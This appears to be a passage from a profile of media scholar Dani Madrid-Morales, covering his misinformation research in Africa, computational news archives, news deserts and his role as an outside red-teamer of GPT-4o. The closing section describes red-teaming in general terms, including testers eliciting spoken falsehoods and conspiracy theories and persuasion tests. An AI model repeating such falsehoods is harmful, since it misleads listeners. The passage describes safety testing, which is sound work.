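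Several professionals had a low opinion of the public. A Senegalese radio journalist called audiences "so gullible that they believe in everything they see." The users described more varied behaviour, which the researchers sorted into three types:

- Engaged users, who tended to be younger or better educated, checked sources and compared reports. A clerk in Kisumu, Kenya, searched for a massacre photograph that someone had passed off as local and found that no television station had shown it.
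- Detached users ignored anything doubtful. A student in Dakar said that checking everything on social media might take too much time.
- Analogue users, who were often older and rural, asked relatives, phoned the sender or waited for the radio. One Senegalese trader could not read and had his children read his WhatsApp messages aloud.

People moved between these types depending on the topic and who had sent the message. The clerk's method also works better for some claims than others, because television stations would report a real massacre but don't report on most job advertisements, real or fake.

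Madrid-Morales and colleagues argue that by blaming the audience, professionals draw attention away from the political and economic elites who produce much of the misinformation. The criticism is fair, though the users may overstate their own good habits. The researchers recruited the users through two research firms and interviewed them remotely, so the sample leaves out people who don't use social media.

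The interviews in the 2024 and 2025 articles share dates, countries and many interviewee codes, so both articles appear to use largely the same interviews with professionals. They should not count as independent confirmation of each other. The articles report which remedies people prefer, but do not test whether media literacy lessons or fact-checks change what people believe or share.

### Coalitions at election time

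His most recent work in this area is about organisations rather than individuals. In *How civil society coalition-building affects information integrity during elections* (2026), Madrid-Morales, Wasserman and colleagues including Nicola Davies-Laubscher and Fatoumata Sow studied the Democratic Republic of Congo, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa, which all held elections between 2022 and 2024. They used 36 interviews with members of civil society organisations, fact-checkers, regulators and media professionals.

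The interviewees had built coalitions despite having little money. Some linked fact-checkers with community media and grassroots organisations, which could help reach people like those described in the focus groups, who can't afford the data to open a correction on a website. The coalitions also dealt directly with regulators and social media companies. The researchers want this work to continue between elections so that coalitions don't have to start again before each vote.

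*Tackling Disinformation, Information Manipulation and Interference in Four African Elections*, a report on elections in the same four countries, likewise calls for journalists, civil society, election commissions and policymakers to work together. It treats electoral disinformation as a problem of governance as well as technology. Interviews with people involved in this work can show how coalitions operate and what they find useful, but not whether voters saw or believed fewer falsehoods as a result.

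### The argument of *Disinformation in the Global South*

Madrid-Morales and Wasserman's 2022 book continues their argument against treating the United States and Europe as the standard for research on false information. Most studies of "fake news" came after the 2016 American election, but the problem is much older in Africa. Colonial governments controlled the press, and many of their successors did too, so people turned to rumour, songs and jokes to get news and to mock those in power. A researcher who starts with 2016 may mistake this history for a side effect of social media, or assume that Africans distrust the news for the same reasons as Americans do.

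The collection includes chapters on what people in Kinshasa mean by misinformation, responses in Kenya and policy lessons from the Global South. According to the University of Sheffield, Madrid-Morales's contributions include a chapter on methods for comparing disinformation across countries.

His focus groups support much of this argument. The students in six countries did not show the general hostility to the media that some Western studies describe, and they often used established news outlets to check what they saw online. Their political jokes are also easier to understand alongside local traditions of satire. Other findings resemble those from outside Africa. People in Singapore also share doubtful stories to warn others, and people in many countries blame older people for misinformation. The evidence supports comparing countries rather than assuming that Africa is either typical or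 exceptional.

His own research has a geographical bias too. All but one of these African studies include Kenya, and most of the other countries are English-speaking. The inclusion of Senegal and the Democratic Republic of Congo only partly corrects this bias.

### Everyday disinformation in Armenia

Madrid-Morales's 2025–26 project with Ilya Yablokov also studies disinformation in everyday life, among young rural people, displaced people and older women in Armenia. ISRF's *A Digital Ethnography of Everyday Disinformation in Armenia* (2025) criticises existing research for concentrating on technology and using a narrow range of methods. The project examines how disinformation affects people's trust, relationships and access to accurate information.

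ISRF describes the project's aims but reports no results. Digital ethnography could fill a gap in the African studies, which mostly recorded what people remembered or were willing to say. By following someone's media use over time, a researcher may see whether that person checks messages before forwarding them. The method usually covers few people, so it is better suited to explaining how a habit works than to measuring how common it is among Armenians.

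## Computational methods and work on generative AI

Madrid-Morales used interviews and focus groups to record what a few dozen or a few hundred people said. His other main method is computational text analysis, which uses software to find patterns in more text than people could read. He used it to study COVID-19 coverage in 30 African countries, and later to find out which parts of Africa the continent's news websites ignore. His record on generative AI is much shorter. The clearest item is OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which lists him among the outside testers of one of the company's models.

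### An archive of African news

Researchers can usually find American and British news articles in commercial databases, but these hold much less African news. In *Using Computational Text Analysis Tools to Study African Online News Content* (2020), Madrid-Morales described this gap and the drawbacks of using commercial search engines instead. He also showed how researchers could build their own archives with R, a free programming language. A program first downloads articles from news websites (web scraping) and converts them into a format that is easier to store and analyse. Other programs then sort and describe the texts and turn the results into charts or maps.

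*Corpus of African Digital News from 600 Websites Formatted for Text Mining* (Madrid-Morales, Lindner and Periyasamy, 2021) presents a public dataset of more than 200,000 articles that 600 African news organisations published between 4 December 2020 and 3 January 2021. The researchers removed punctuation and very common English words, and reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms, so that "voted" becomes "vote". This makes words easier to count but loses some meaning. For example, many standard lists of common words include "not", and removing it makes "did not resign" look like "resign". The data are therefore better for studying which subjects the news covered than what was reported about them.

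He is now developing a live version, which collects news from hundreds of organisations in about three dozen countries, according to the University of Sheffield. Other groups have built similar archives. Ndulue, Roberts and Abraham used one to study coverage of health research in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and narrowed more than 5 million possible articles to 2,917 that were clearly on the subject.

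### Places that the news leaves out

A news desert is a place with little or no local news. Researchers in the United States mostly use the term for towns that have lost their newspapers, but much of Africa never had a local press. In *A Computational Mapping of Online News Deserts on African News Websites*, Madrid-Morales, Rodríguez-Amat and Lindner (2023) therefore extended the term to places that existing news websites seldom mention. They looked for cities and countries that get little coverage in the rest of the continent, and for parts of Nigeria and South Africa that get little coverage on their own country's websites.

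They started with directories of news organisations, added sites from a web-traffic service and checked the list by hand. This left more than 1,200 sites in 39 countries, including established newspapers, aggregators and gossip sites. Their software visited each site twice a day and downloaded anything new, collecting English articles from March to May 2021 and French articles from April to May. After removing duplicates and very short items, they had 519,004 articles, 53% of them in English.

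A second program searched these articles for the exact names of 11,120 cities around the world. For Nigeria and South Africa, the researchers used more detailed lists of places and compared the number of mentions with population density.

Lagos had 14,500 mentions and Paris 10,813. Barcelona had 4,115, more than Johannesburg (2,773) or Harare (2,675). The researchers suggest that African newsrooms depend on foreign news agencies and can't afford to report much from neighbouring countries. Football probably also explains a good part of Barcelona's total, since a program that matches names counts mentions of the club as mentions of the city.

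Some large African cities, such as Cabinda in Angola and Dire Dawa in Ethiopia, hardly appeared. But the article's supplementary materials list no English-language sites from either country, and the study left out Portuguese and Amharic, the main languages of their media. The low counts therefore probably show that foreign websites ignore these cities, but they are weak evidence about coverage at home. The sample affects the high counts as well. In a separate count, Nigerian sites mentioned Lagos 12,188 times, while all the other African sites together mentioned it only 460 times.

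In Nigeria, 41% of stories on domestic sites named a city in the country, compared with about 17% in South Africa. In both countries, domestic sites tended to mention densely populated cities more often. The correlation between population density and mentions was 0.78 in Nigeria and 0.66 in South Africa, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The news deserts are exceptions, such as several crowded parts of Nigeria that show few mentions on the researchers' map. The researchers identified these by eye and did not set a threshold for how few mentions make a place a desert.

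The article wrongly gives the share of stories on other countries' sites that mention South Africa as less than 0.04%. Based on its own counts, the share is about 0.8%, the same as for Nigeria.

### What the software misses

Some places share their names with people or ordinary words, such as George, a city in South Africa's Western Cape, and Discovery, a suburb of Johannesburg. Madrid-Morales and colleagues used machine learning to filter out some of the resulting false matches, but they say the method needs refining. The opposite error is also possible, because a village missing from the list of places will seem to have no coverage. The software also couldn't collect articles behind paywalls, which excluded the *Daily Maverick* in South Africa and the *Nation* in Kenya.

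The study's biggest gap is news in African languages. The researchers acknowledge that this news may be more local and less dependent on foreign agencies, so leaving it out could make news deserts look larger than they are. The study also omits community radio stations, many of which broadcast in local languages, so a town with a good Hausa-language station could still look like a news desert. In a 2022 survey by Afrobarometer, a pan-African polling project, 69% of people regularly listened to radio news, while 38% regularly got news online.

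In *Beyond “Emergencies?”*, Wright, Madrid-Morales and Barrie (2025) analysed 1.1 million English-language news items containing the word "humanitarian" from 92 countries. They considered using several languages but decided against it because translation accuracy varies and "humanitarian" has many meanings.

The researchers wanted to test Craig Calhoun's claim that the world's media present suffering as a series of sudden emergencies, which outsiders must relieve quickly, and neglect the underlying causes. They used word embeddings, which give each word a list of numbers based on the words around it, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. They measured how close "humanitarian" was to eight words chosen by a panel of experts, including "crisis", "urgent" and "rescue", and grouped 25 countries by the results. They then examined how journalists in each group used particular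 words.

Coverage in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada and Australia fitted Calhoun's description best. Elsewhere, journalists tended to combine emergencies with longer-term subjects such as security and development. But the differences could be small. The closeness score for "help" was 0.228 in Britain and the United States and 0.207 in Russia and Ecuador. Wright and colleagues do not claim that differences between countries are statistically significant. English-language news from countries such as China or Egypt is often meant for foreigners and local elites, so it may differ from what most people there read.

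Madrid-Morales has also begun to study video, which he left out of his COVID-19 research. At a conference in Brazil in October 2025, he presented *Disrupting or Conforming*, a computational analysis of international news about Africa on YouTube. One of its starting points is a debate over whether YouTube makes room for other voices or mainly extends the reach of established media.

### Language models and the newsroom simulator

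Large language models also represent words as lists of numbers, but they use these numbers to predict the next word and so generate text. The humanitarian study used word embeddings only to measure how journalists write, so it is not research on generative AI. No title in the University of Sheffield's list of Madrid-Morales's publications mentions AI or language models.

Madrid-Morales offers to supervise doctoral research on political communication and language models, though none of his three current students is working on this topic. In the announcement of his journal post, he spoke of how fast these models are changing everyday life but didn't say whether he thinks the change is good or bad.

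In Madrid-Morales's newsroom simulator, newsroomsim.org, students make editorial decisions in real time and work with wire content, the stories that news agencies send to subscribers. Teachers elsewhere can ask him for access. It is unclear from the university's description whether the simulator uses generative AI.

### Testing GPT-4o

OpenAI lists Dani Madrid-Morales and Herman Wasserman among the red-teamers of GPT-4o in the model's system card, a document about its abilities, risks and safety tests. Red-teamers deliberately try to make an AI system produce harmful or false output so that its makers can fix the weakness. The list doesn't include affiliations, but since the two names appear together, they almost certainly refer to the Sheffield and Stellenbosch scholars.

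GPT-4o can take in text, sound, images and video. OpenAI released a text version first, and the card deals mainly with the risks of letting the model hold spoken conversations. More than 100 outside testers took part between early March and late June 2024. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. Their fields included political science, law, medicine, cybersecurity and misinformation. They worked in four phases:

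| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | What testers could give it | Type of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early, still in development | Sound and text | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | With early safety measures | Sound, images and text | Single and longer exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | With improved safety measures | Sound, images and text | Longer exchanges |
| 4 | 65 | Near-final, in the iPhone app | Sound and video | Longer exchanges in real time |

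These numbers add up to 170, but the card lists just under 100 people, so many testers probably worked in more than one phase. OpenAI asked them to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and stress-test its safety measures. Their tests covered misinformation, bias, fraud, impersonation, privacy, copyright and performance in different languages, among other topics.

OpenAI turned some of the problems the testers found into repeatable tests that it could score with software, human reviewers or both. It sometimes reused their material with a range of voices to check whether a safety measure still worked. It also used some of their findings to generate artificial data aimed at particular problems.

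The testers got the model to repeat falsehoods and conspiracy theories aloud. Earlier models had done the same in writing, but some testers worried that a voice would be more persuasive, especially an emotional one. OpenAI tested persuasion separately with more than 3,800 people in the United States. Audio clips from the model changed people's political preferences 78% as much as clips by humans, and conversations with it 65% as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI rated the risk from the voice version as low. That rating is based on American participants, and Madrid-Morales and Wasserman's research gives reasons to be careful about applying American results in Africa.

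Given their expertise, OpenAI probably wanted them to test for misinformation, perhaps about African politics. The card lists Madrid-Morales among the people who helped with the testing, but it doesn't link anyone on the list to a topic, a phase or a finding. It also says that taking part does not mean endorsing OpenAI's policies or its plans for releasing the model.

Work by other researchers in the same card shows why testers with regional knowledge are useful. David Adelani, Jonas Kgomo, Ed Bayes and colleagues translated a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions into five African languages. GPT-4o answered 81% correctly in English, but only 64% in Swahili, 59% in Hausa and 51% in Yoruba. It did better than GPT-4 in all five languages, and its gap with English was smaller. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI has released newer models since.
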